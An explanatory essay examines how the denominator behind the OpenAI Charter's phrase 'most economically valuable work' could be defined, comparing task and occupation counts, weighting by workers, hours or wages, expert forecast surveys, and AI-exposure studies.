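# How to count "most economically valuable work": choosing the denominator

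## The phrase and the parts of the calculation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad abilities, unlike a program that does one thing, such as playing chess. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. In a widely quoted phrase, the Charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* quoted this wording on 10 April 2018, when the Charter was new.

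Unlike older tests of machine intelligence, such as passing for a person in conversation, the Charter's definition of AGI refers to the economy. It depends on the share of all economically valuable work that a system can do better than people. Calculating that share requires a denominator, the total amount of such work, but the Charter doesn't say how to measure it. Economic statistics offer several candidates, which can lead to different answers about whether the same system is AGI.

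OpenAI also made a promise that depends on the term. If a safety-conscious project with suitable values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, so anyone who wanted to hold OpenAI to the promise would need to know what counts as success. Eight years later, Altman (2026) restated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone in *Our principles* but added no definition, so the 2018 phrase is still the one to interpret. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) read the new text as putting less emphasis on AGI than the Charter had.

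### The undefined words

"Most" leaves open how large the share must be and what it is a share of. The calculations here use the ordinary English meaning, more than half, though some readers will take it to mean "nearly all". The total could be a list of occupations, a number of workers, a number of hours or a sum of money. "Most" could also modify "valuable", so that the phrase refers only to the highest-value work, but the missing "the" makes that reading less likely.

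"Economically valuable" can act as a filter or as a weight. As a filter, it determines which work is counted, and all included work counts equally. It would include roofing, for example, but not humming in the shower. As a weight, it makes an hour of surgery count for more than an hour of stacking shelves because somebody pays more for it. The grammar of the sentence fits the filter slightly better, but "economically" suggests adding up dollars. Measuring the value is also difficult because what buyers pay for something can be far from what it is worth to them. Tap water, for example, is worth much more to most people than the price they pay for it.

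"Work" might mean whole jobs, the activities within them, or hours spent. It may or may not include unpaid work. A restaurant cook and a parent making dinner do much the same thing, but employment statistics include only the cook's work.

"Outperform" lacks a standard of comparison. A system could beat the average worker but lose to a good one, or produce worse work at a hundredth of the cost. "Outperform" and "highly autonomous" determine the numerator, the share of work that AI is judged able to do. The other words determine the denominator, so people who agree completely about what AI can do can still reach different answers.

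### Earlier tests that counted jobs

The idea of measuring machines against the job market predates OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, recounts the proposal. Nilsson first required that programs be able to perform the jobs people ordinarily perform. He then allowed that the capability to automate those jobs would be enough, whether or not any employer had used it, partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips did. This distinction matters for the Charter's phrase because the share of work AI could do differs from the share it has taken over, and "outperform" most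 naturally refers to the share it could do.

In the essay, MIRI also sketched how to run such a test. Testers would agree on a list of "economically important jobs", write a vocational exam for each, and see how many the machine passes. For a truck driver, the exam would be the written and driving tests for a commercial licence. MIRI concedes that this is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass them all.

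In the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) showed students 22 jobs from an online list of more than 1,500 and asked whether machines could do them. The jobs included paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher, geographer and retail salesperson. Geographer and retail salesperson each take up one line, although shops employ vastly more people than geography does. Anyone who counts how many of the listed jobs machines can do has already chosen the number of occupations as the denominator, perhaps without noticing. The 2024 paper *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the employment test covers visible, paid jobs and leaves out the digital tasks for which people tend to get no pay.

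The word "most" was already ambiguous in a survey of experts before OpenAI used it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a questionnaire from 2012 and 2013 about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought it might have been better to specify "most" as well, because it could mean most professions or the professions that most working people do. Retail salespeople and geographers have equal weight if professions are counted, but salespeople have far more if working people are counted. The median respondent gave such machines an even chance of existing by 2040, but the answers do not show which meaning each respondent had in mind. The meaning of "outperform" also depends on whom the machines are compared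 with. A later question, about superintelligence, changed the comparison from a typical human to "every human in most professions".

The survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) largely avoided the problem of choosing a denominator by asking when unaided machines would accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Machines that can do every task can do all of the work, however its value is calculated. But "every" is a much stricter standard than "most", because machines would fail to meet it if human workers were still better or cheaper at a single task.

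### The formula

The Charter's phrase amounts to asking for a weighted average. Divide the work into units, such as occupations, and number them from 1 to n. For each unit, f is the fraction of its work that AI can do, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight, meaning how much the unit counts in the total. Then:

share = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The first bracket is the numerator and the second is the denominator. If "most" means more than half, AI crosses the threshold when the share exceeds 0.5. A strict employment test is the special case where every f is 1 or 0, because a machine either passes a job's exam or fails it.

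Suppose there are only two occupations, and AI can do 80% of one and 20% of the other. With equal weights, the share of work AI can do is 50%. If the occupation that AI handles well counts three times as much, the share is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) ÷ 4, or 65%. With the weights reversed, it is 35%, even though AI's abilities are the same in all three cases.

Only the relative size of the weights matters, so it makes no difference whether pay is weekly or yearly as long as every unit uses the same period. The share can never fall below the lowest f or rise above the highest, which is why weights drop out when AI can do everything. How far they move the answer in other cases depends on whether the heavy units are the ones AI is good at:

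share = plain average of f + (covariance of w and f ÷ average of w)

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the example with weights of 3 and 1, the covariance is 0.3 and the average weight is 2. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives 0.15, and adding that to the plain average of 0.5 gives 65% again. If pay were unrelated to what AI can do, weighting by pay would not change the result, and there would be no reason to dispute the weights.

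### The statistics that fill it in

An occupation is a category of job in official statistics, such as accountant or roofer. A task is one activity within an occupation, such as preparing a tax return or laying shingles. For the United States, the usual source for both is O*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor. According to an early description, version 5.1 covered more than 950 occupations, with ratings for such things as the importance and frequency of what each involves. O*NET's occupational codes follow the government's standard classification of jobs, so an analyst can match an occupation's tasks with employment and wage data from another source.

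Much of the research on AI and jobs starts from these tasks and rates their exposure, meaning whether AI could speed them up. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used version 29.2 of the database, which has 18,786 tasks. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which gave 11,768 tasks, or 62.6%. Earlier work by Eloundou and colleagues required a 50% saving.

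The 62.6% figure does not show that AI can already do most work. Somebody who saves a tenth of the time on a task still spends the other nine tenths on it, and the percentage counts each task once, regardless of how many people do it or for how long. O*NET's *AI Impact Review*, a survey of methods for indexing AI's effect on occupations, notes that research in this field covers both automating a job and helping a person do it. Exposure can reflect either, but the f in the formula counts only work that the system does itself and does better than a person.

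The other terms concern money. A wage bill is the total of each worker's hours multiplied by their hourly pay. Value added is the value of what a firm produces minus the cost of what it buys from other firms. A bakery that sells $1,000 of bread a day and spends $400 on flour, electricity and other supplies has a value added of $600. If its wage bill is $350, the other $250 goes to the owner, the landlord, the lenders and the tax office. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the sum of value added across a country, adjusted for taxes and subsidies on products. Adding up sales instead would count the flour twice, once when the mill sells it and again when the bakery sells the bread.

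### The choices

To get a number out of the formula, somebody has to answer these questions, or let a dataset answer them by default:

1. Is the unit an occupation or a task?
2. Does each unit count by its workers, its hours or its wages?
3. Does the total stop at what workers earn, or does it take in all of output, including the part that goes to owners of buildings, machines and land?
4. What date do the weights come from, and do they stay fixed once AI starts to change prices and jobs?
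5. Does the count cover all work, or only cognitive work, or only work that a person can do remotely, through a computer and a network connection?
6. If the evidence is a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, what body of work do the problems represent?
7. Is the total one country's work or the world's?
8. Does unpaid housework, care and volunteering count, and at what wage?
9. Is value the market price, or the full benefit to the buyer, which may be much larger?
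10. What happens to work that customers want precisely because a person does it, such as a live concert?

The answers affect each other. For example, unpaid care has no wage, so anyone who weights work by wages has to decide how to treat it. It can be included without inventing a price if the work is weighted by hours instead.

### The example economy

A small invented economy makes it possible to try the choices one at a time. It has 100 workers in five groups.

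| Group | Workers | Weekly hours each | Hourly pay | Fraction of hours AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 10 | 40 | $60 | 80% |
| Managers and professionals | 20 | 50 | $50 | 60% |
| Clerks | 15 | 40 | $25 | 90% |
| Shop and care workers | 30 | 30 | $15 | 20% |
| Builders and drivers | 25 | 44 | $25 | 10% |

Together, the ten analysts work 400 hours and earn $24,000 a week. Repeating the calculation for every group and adding the results gives 4,000 hours and $130,000 in wages a week.

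These figures are illustrative, not estimates of a real economy. The last column is an assumption. The 80% for analysts means that AI outperforms people in 80% of the hours analysts work, by whatever test of "outperform" the reader prefers. Real fractions would be at least as hard to agree on as the weights, and they would vary among the people in each group. They stay constant here so that any change in the share comes from the denominator. Whatever the weights, the share lies between 10%, the figure for builders and drivers, and 90%, the figure for clerks, so it can be well below or well above one half.

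## Counting occupations or counting tasks

The units in the formula can be occupations or tasks. Government statistics count people by occupation, but most research on what AI can do rates tasks, so analysts often have to convert between the two. The conversion method greatly affects the result. Two well-known estimates of the share of American jobs that machines could take over, published three years apart, were 47% and 9%.

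### How much of a job is enough

AI can usually do some parts of a job and not others, so an occupation count needs a second threshold, inside the job, before anyone can apply the word "most" to the total. The threshold could be every task, more than half of them, or only the core tasks, which O*NET separates from the supplemental ones. In the example economy, the number of occupations that pass depends heavily on this choice:

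| AI must be able to do | Occupations that pass | Share of occupations | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the work | None | 0% | 0% |
| At least 90% | Clerks | 20% | 15% |
| At least 80% | Clerks, analysts | 40% | 25% |
| More than half | Clerks, analysts, managers and professionals | 60% | 45% |

With the loosest of these thresholds, AI can do most occupations, but those occupations employ fewer than half of the workers. Averaging the five fractions without the inner threshold gives (80 + 60 + 90 + 20 + 10) ÷ 5, or 52%, which is just over half.

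A pass mark also hides progress that doesn't cross it. If AI went from doing 10% of the builders' and drivers' work to doing 45%, the number of occupations above 50% would stay at three, while the average would rise from 52% to 59%.

There is no standard pass mark. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) used 80% when reporting how much of their own current work people expected AI to be able to do by 2030. Over half of the staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the survey, expected AI to reach that level in their own jobs, compared with 5% of US workers. At 80%, the analysts in the example only just qualify.

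### How finely to cut the list

Some O*NET task statements cover several activities. One chiropractor's task, for example, includes reading a patient's history, examining the patient and interpreting x-rays to reach a diagnosis. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, split it into three activities and rated the history-taking as much easier for AI than the examination or the diagnosis. Across the whole database, the same procedure turned 18,796 tasks into 23,850 units.

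Splitting a task into three makes the ratings more accurate because a rater no longer has to give one verdict on three different things. But in a plain count, the task then counts three times. If a job has four tasks and AI can do one of them, the share is 25%. Splitting that task into three raises the share to 50% (three of six), and splitting one of the others instead lowers it to about 17% (one of six), though neither the job nor the AI has changed. Dividing the original task's weight among its three parts fixes this.

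Lists of occupations have the same weakness. If a statistician divides the clerks in the example into payroll clerks, data-entry clerks and receptionists, each 90% automatable, then five of seven occupations (71%) are more than half automatable, up from 60%. The average of the fractions rises from 52% to 63%. The share of workers stays at 45% because nobody has changed jobs.

A plain count also ignores how often people do each task. O*NET's frequency scale runs from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more", but an annual report and an hourly duty each count as one task. An office worker might spend ten hours a year writing the report and two hours every working day answering enquiries. If those were the worker's only tasks, AI that could write the report but not answer enquiries could do half the tasks but only about 2% of the work, measured in hours.

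The choice of task weights may matter less in practice than it seems. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) used a language model to score 19,265 O*NET task statements and gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Weighting the tasks equally, by importance, or by frequency instead left the occupations' scores essentially unchanged. The covariance formula predicts this if AI is about as good at frequent tasks as at rare ones. However, frequency doesn't measure time spent, since a task that comes up every hour may take only a minute. The result also concerns averages within occupations, so it doesn't settle how much weight each occupation should get.

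The problem is larger when someone counts tasks across the whole economy. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can do more than 90% of all economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The survey used the tasks in O*NET. On a list of 18,796 tasks, machines could fail almost 1,880 and still qualify, which is enough to cover every task in about 92 occupations with an average number of tasks. If those included shop assistants, nurses, cooks and lorry drivers, machines would meet the definition but be unable to do the jobs of a large part of the workforce.

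### What the unit did to published estimates

The 47% comes from *The Future of Employment*, which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University first circulated in 2013. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, trained a statistical classifier on those labels, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of US employment. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) surveyed 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists and a group of non-experts, who also had to classify each of the 70 training occupations as a whole.

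Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in 2016 that people with the same job title do different things. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, they used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks to estimate how automatable each person's job was. By their estimate, only about 9% of US jobs were highly automatable.

Both figures are shares of workers, but they differ because one comes from rating whole occupations and the other from rating individual jobs. Suppose the pass mark is 70%, and AI can do all of the work of six analysts in the example economy but only half of the work of the other four, who spend more time with clients. The average is still 80%, so all ten analysts pass if the occupation is rated as a whole, but only six pass if each job is rated separately. Rating individual jobs can also give the higher figure. If AI could do 90% of the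 work of ten of the twenty managers and 30% of the work of the rest, the occupation would fail with an average of 60%, but ten managers would pass individually. Arntz and her colleagues got a lower number because many people in supposedly high-risk occupations reported work that was hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face.

Both estimates predate large language models, so neither is evidence about present AI. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks by whether a language model, alone or with added software, could cut the time they take by at least half without loss of quality. Much of the later research builds on these ratings. They estimated that about 80% of US workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected. Both figures come from the same ratings, so raising the threshold from 10% to 50%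 of a worker's tasks was enough to cut the share of workers by about three quarters.

More recent ratings still depend on the test used and the unit counted. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga kept the test of a 50% time saving but separately rated how much judgement a task needs, whether it is physical, and whether rules restrict who may do it. They found that 40.2% of US labour time goes on tasks that are fully digital, need no specialist expertise and face no professional or legal barrier. Professional standards, licensing laws and the need for an accountable person block tasks that take up another 19.6%.

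Gan used a test closer to the one required for the Charter's phrase: whether a leading language model with typical tools can do the task as stated, to a professional standard. The average share of tasks that met this test was 36% across 798 occupations and 49% across the 400 white-collar ones. Each occupation counts once in these averages, so they are real-world counterparts of the 52% in the example economy. Both are below one half, though the white-collar average is only just below. But meeting a professional standard isn't the same as outperforming people, and the scores are a language model's judgements of written task descriptions, not observations of an AI doing the work.

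### Every task, or every occupation?

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, asks about both tasks and occupations. Its task question keeps the standard of the 2017 survey paper, "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and its occupation question asks when machines could meet that standard in every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, explains that both questions instruct respondents to ignore aspects of work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

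If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close together, with the occupations no later than the tasks. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave each event a 50% chance:

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
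| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, had 352 respondents. In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the task question and 774 answered the occupation question. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), that round had 1,580 respondents in total, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

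According to the results post for *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI*, some participants got the task question and others got the occupation question, so individual researchers were not contradicting themselves. Still, a gap of more than fifty years in four successive rounds is hard to attribute to chance. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expected AI to do everything better than people and then sit unused for generations, even while it was doing the AI research.

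Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to some differences between the questions. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expected a war or a collapse might give a later date for occupations, though many respondents would have to expect this to produce a 69-year gap.

In their 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggested that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Their survey gives some reason to doubt this. When respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Some healthcare work is physical, but construction and transport were not in the top five.

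The preprint also suggests that people may have answered the occupation question with adoption in mind, despite the instruction. That would help explain the later dates for occupations. Software that can do every task in surgery is easier to picture than a world without surgeons, which would also require hospitals, patients and regulators to agree.

The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they had named as one of the last to be automated. A consistent respondent could not then give an earlier date for all occupations than for that one. Respondents who got the task question did not have to think of a hard case. Changes in wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey, too. The estimated wait for machines that can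 do every task was 34 years when respondents were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, but 17 years when they were given probabilities and asked for years.

A separate calculation gives weak support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started in it, and extrapolated from the answers. The median result was 19 more years, compared with 24 for every task and 93 for every occupation. The support is weak because the method covers one research area at a time and ignores any acceleration. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the answers to the task and occupation questions, which gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

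Weights can't explain any of this, because both questions are about machines that can do everything. The choice between "task" and "occupation" seems to affect how people imagine the work as well as how they add it up.

### The case for each unit

Employers hire people for whole jobs. An accountant has to notice which problem matters, chase the missing invoice, remember what the client said in March and take the blame for mistakes. Task lists leave out much of this. An AI system could pass a test on every listed task and still be unable to do the job for a week, so the words "highly autonomous" in the Charter's phrase give some support to testing whole occupations.

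Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga point out that speeding up one task does little for an occupation's output if another task is the bottleneck. They think this is a small problem for now because jobs tend to combine tasks with similar requirements. Their own example of a chiropractor is a counterexample, since the job involves both reading notes and manipulating spines.

One reply is that coordination is also work, so a rater can include it as a task. Another is that employers can rearrange jobs. If AI does 80% of the ten analysts' work, 80 of their 400 weekly hours remain, which is enough work for two people. A strict occupation count still puts the automatable share of analysts' work at zero, because no analyst's job is fully automatable, even though the firm might need only two analysts. But the firm can make that change only if the remaining work can be done separately from the automated work.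 Someone who presents the findings, for example, may need to have done some of the analysis.

The main argument for counting tasks is that automation often changes jobs without eliminating them. A co-author of *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* used photographs and Anthropic's Claude to diagnose a plumbing problem at home and fix it without calling a plumber. Plumbing is nowhere near fully automatable, but the AI did the part of this repair that needed a plumber's knowledge. A task count can include that part, which an all-or-nothing occupation count would miss. The weakness of a task count is that it takes the existing division of work as given and omits whatever the people who wrote the task list left out.

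The Charter's phrase refers to "work", not jobs or professions, which is a reason to count tasks. If AI could do 80% of the work in every occupation, a strict occupation count would still give 0%, yet it would be odd to deny that such a system could do most work. "Highly autonomous" suggests counting whole jobs, but autonomy is better handled in the numerator, by giving AI credit for a task only if it can also handle the coordination that goes with it. Each occupation can then be scored by the fraction of its work that AI can do, instead of as a pass or a fail. The occupation's weight has to be based on something other than the number of tasks listed for it.

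## Weighting by workers, hours or wages

An occupation can count in the total by the number of people who do it, the hours they work or the money they earn. In the example economy, this choice determines whether AI passes one half:

| Group | Share of workers | Share of hours | Share of pay | Fraction AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 10% | 10% | 18.5% | 80% |
| Managers and professionals | 20% | 25% | 38.5% | 60% |
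| Clerks | 15% | 15% | 11.5% | 90% |
| Shop and care workers | 30% | 22.5% | 10.4% | 20% |
| Builders and drivers | 25% | 27.5% | 21.2% | 10% |
| Share of all work AI can do | 42% | 43.75% | 52.4% | |

Weighting by workers counts each person equally, whether they work ten hours a week or sixty. This suits questions about people, such as how many may need retraining. The 42% is the fraction of a worker's job that AI can do, averaged over all 100 workers, and doesn't mean that AI could replace 42 of them. Forty-five of the workers are in occupations where AI can do more than half of the work, so a headline about "the share of workers" could refer to either figure.

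Weighting by hours treats every hour as equal, which suits questions about how much human labour AI could free. Economists often convert hours into full-time equivalents (FTEs) by dividing them by the hours in a full-time job. If full time is 40 hours a week, the 30 shop and care workers amount to 22.5 FTEs. The conversion doesn't change any group's share of the total, because everyone's hours are divided by the same number.

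Weighting by wages treats every dollar of pay as equal, so one hour of an analyst's work at $60 counts as much as four hours of shop work at $15. The result is the share of employers' spending on labour that goes to work AI can do. Hours are a natural choice if "economically valuable" in the Charter's phrase only determines which work is counted, and wages are the usual choice if it also determines how much that work counts.

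### Why the wage share is higher

Weighting by hours instead of workers adds only 1.75 points in the example. The figure rises because managers work long weeks and their work is fairly automatable, while shop and care workers work short weeks and AI can't do most of their work. Builders and drivers partly offset this because they work longer than average and AI can do very little of their work.

Switching from hours to wages adds 8.7 points. The covariance formula shows where they come from if each of the 4,000 hours worked in a week is a separate unit. Let p be the pay for that hour, which serves as its weight, and f the fraction of it that AI can do. The wage-bill share is the average of (p × f) divided by the average of p. Since the covariance of p and f is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, this becomes:

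wage-bill share = average of f + (covariance of p and f ÷ average of p)

The average of f over all hours is the hours share, so the last term is the entire difference between the two figures. In the example, average pay is $130,000 ÷ 4,000, or $32.50 an hour. The average of (p × f) is $17.04, and $32.50 × 0.4375 is $14.22, so the covariance is $2.82. Dividing that by $32.50 gives 0.087, or 8.7 percentage points.

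Each group's contribution to the covariance is its share of hours, times the gap between its pay and average pay, times the gap between its automatable fraction and the average fraction:

| Group | Pay compared with average | Automatable fraction compared with average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | +$27.50 | +36.25 points | +0.997 |
| Managers and professionals | +$17.50 | +16.25 points | +0.711 |
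| Clerks | −$7.50 | +46.25 points | −0.520 |
| Shop and care workers | −$17.50 | −23.75 points | +0.935 |
| Builders and drivers | −$7.50 | −33.75 points | +0.696 |

Shop and care workers contribute almost as much as analysts, although AI can do little of their work. Because their pay is low, weighting by wages reduces the share of work that AI can't do. Clerks also earn less than average, but their low pay has the opposite effect because AI can do nearly all of their work.

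The wage-weighted share falls below the hours-weighted share when AI is better at the low-paid hours than the high-paid ones. Suppose that AI could still do 90% of the clerks' work, but 60% of the work in shops, care, building and driving, and only 20% of the work of analysts and managers. Its share would be 52.5% by workers, 50.5% by hours and 40.7% by wages. This AI would exceed one half by workers and by hours but not by wages, which is the opposite of the original AI's result.

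Older kinds of automation fit this second pattern better. Economists long expected computers and industrial machines to take over routine tasks, which a person could write out as a set of rules. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that routine tasks take up 36.9% of American labour time but only 30.1% of pay. If a machine could do all the routine tasks and nothing else, the share of work it could do would be almost seven percentage points lower when weighted by wages than when weighted by hours.

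### How much time each task takes

Payroll records show how many hours people work, but not how they divide those hours between tasks. Anyone who weights tasks by hours has to estimate that division. Bouquet and Sheffi, both at MIT, estimate it from workers' answers to O*NET surveys.

The survey asks whether a task is part of the worker's job and, if so, how often the worker does it. Bouquet and Sheffi convert the answers into yearly counts. "Yearly or less" becomes 1, and the other six answers become 4, 24, 104, 260 (daily), 780 (several times a day) and 2,080 (hourly or more). A worker who never does the task counts as 0. If 80% of workers in an occupation do a task, half of them daily and half 24 times a year, the average is 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 24), or about 114 times a year.

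They then divide each task's yearly count by the total for all the tasks in the job. For farm labour contractors, who recruit and manage crews for farms, supervising workers accounts for about 471 of the 1,960 task occasions a year, or 24%. Paying workers accounts for 17%.

These shares equal shares of time only if every task takes the same amount of time per occasion, which is an odd assumption for this job because supervising a crew surely takes longer than paying it. If each occasion of supervision took twice as long as any other task, its share of time would be 39%. O*NET doesn't collect data on duration, so Bouquet and Sheffi had to make some assumption about it.

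They tested the assumption by supposing that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. If non-routine tasks take twice as long, the original shares still explain 86% of the variation in the new ones. If they take five times as long, this falls to 56%. They also tried other ways of converting survey answers into yearly counts. When they reduced the ratio between the most and least frequent answers from 2,080 to 100, the original shares still explained 97% of the variation. With a version based on a 365-day year, the figure was 67%, though the ranking of tasks stayed much the same.

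Bouquet and Sheffi think durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten, but that limit seems too low for office work. A ten-hour report takes 120 times as long as a five-minute phone call. The test also gives all non-routine tasks the same extra time, so it can't detect errors caused by differences among them. The shares are probably good enough to identify the main tasks in a job, but less reliable for long tasks that people rarely do.

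Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, estimated how long tasks take instead of assuming they all take the same time. They gave a language model many pairs of tasks and asked which task in each pair takes longer to do once. They then looked for durations that fit these comparisons and add up to a normal working day when multiplied by how often people do each task. Comparing two tasks is easier for the model than estimating minutes, but its comparisons could still be wrong.

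Weighting tasks by the time workers spend on them can give very different results from counting tasks. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, and by that measure 44% of massage therapists' tasks were exposed. But the exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records, took only 16% of the therapists' time. Weighting by time changed 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, replacing some clerical jobs with analytical ones. Exposure fell in most occupations but rose in those that were already the most exposed.

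*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) found that weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings barely changed occupations' scores. The weighted and unweighted scores had a correlation of 0.9995. This is probably because the ratings run only from 1 to 5, so no task can count more than five times as much as another. Yearly counts run from 1 to 2,080, so weighting by them could change the result far more. Importance is also a poor guide to time. Barbers rate sterilising their instruments as highly important, but they spend much longer cutting hair.

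### Hours and pay in the United States

To get from jobs to the whole economy, Bouquet and Sheffi multiplied each task's share by the hours and pay of everyone in the occupation, using census survey data for 2024. They then sorted the tasks by the ratings that GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues:

| Could a language model halve the time? | Share of labour time | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|
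| No | 42.9% | 33.6% |
| Yes, with a chatbot alone | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| Yes, with software built on a language model | 42.0% | 51.2% |
| Yes, in either way | 57.0% | 66.3% |

The tasks that need extra software account for a minority of labour time but a majority of pay. Nearly all of them are cognitive, and many involve judgement or dealing with people, as in management. The unexposed tasks are mostly manual and found in lower-paid jobs. By contrast, weighting by wages instead of hours makes almost no difference to the share of tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up, because the people who do them earn about the average wage.

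Together, the two kinds of exposed task have a share of total pay 9.3 points higher than their share of total time, close to the 8.7-point gap in the example economy. An hour of exposed work therefore pays about one and a half times as much as an hour of unexposed work.

Pay is also concentrated in a small number of tasks. The top 5% of tasks by total pay, about 425 out of 8,491, account for 51.2% of the wage bill, coincidentally the same figure as for the software-exposed tasks. The top 5% by labour time account for 44.9% of all labour time. An AI system that could do only the 425 tasks with the most total pay would do just over half of the work measured by wages, but only 5% measured by number of tasks. Some of this concentration reflects the size of occupations, since a task that millions of people do will account for a lot of pay even if each of them earns little.

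These estimates cover only part of the economy. After Bouquet and Sheffi dropped occupations with unusable survey data or no match in the census, their sample covered 65.3% of labour time and 60.8% of pay. It also excludes the self-employed. If none of the missing work were exposed, the 66.3% of sample pay that is exposed would be about 40% of all pay. If all of the missing work were exposed, the exposed share would be about 80%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range includes 50%.

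Exposure is also a weaker standard than outperforming a person. If AI saved exactly half the time on every exposed task and none on the rest, it would save 28.5% of labour time, and the saved hours would account for about 33% of pay. Both figures are well below one half.

The ratings date from 2023. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) replaces them with the judgements of seven newer language models, which were given recent news and research about what AI can do, and keeps the same method of dividing up working time. A task scored 1 if AI alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if AI would need extra software or the ability to interpret images to do so, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.127 for the lowest-paid fifth of workers and 0.493 for the highest-paid fifth, compared with 0.177 and 0.498 under the old ratings. Exposure still rises with pay, so the wage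 share should still be higher than the hours share.

But the new ratings cast doubt on the 51.2%. GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in the categories that need software or image recognition, while the newer models put only 12% to 24% there. Some of the tasks that left those categories moved up to direct exposure, and others dropped to no exposure. The half-point score is also a choice, since it gives partial credit for software that may not exist yet. With half credit, 39 million Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5 on the new ratings. That number falls to 13.9 million with no credit and rises to 48.7 million with full credit. This choice can change the result more than switching from hours to wages does.

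### The Iceberg Index

The best-known attempt to weight AI's abilities by wages is the Iceberg Index, which MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed with several partners, including the state of Utah. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes it as measuring the share of the wage value of American work that comes from skills AI systems can perform, and reports a share of 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion out of $9.4 trillion. The dollar figure seems slightly off, since 11.7% of $9.4 trillion is $1.1 trillion.

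Chopra and colleagues started with O*NET's lists of the skills that 923 occupations require. They collected more than 13,000 AI tools, such as coding assistants and programs that automate office work, and used a language model to judge which skills each tool covers. People reviewed the results. A skill counts as automatable if a language model can use an existing tool for it. The index, which leaves out robots, combines whether each skill is automatable with the skill's importance to the occupation, and with employment and wages.

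The existence of a tool is weak evidence that AI can do the work. A program that fills in expense forms covers part of bookkeeping, but that doesn't show it can handle a disputed invoice. Chopra and colleagues also acknowledge that the index may overstate exposure because it assumes that a skill AI has shown in one occupation carries over to others. But they consider the index conservative because it counts tools already in production rather than what the most advanced models can do in tests.

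A smaller problem is that the wage source described gives median wages, and multiplying the median by the number of workers doesn't give total pay. If three lawyers earn $80,000, $100,000 and $300,000, the median times three is $300,000, but their total pay is $480,000. Occupations with a few very high earners therefore count for too little.

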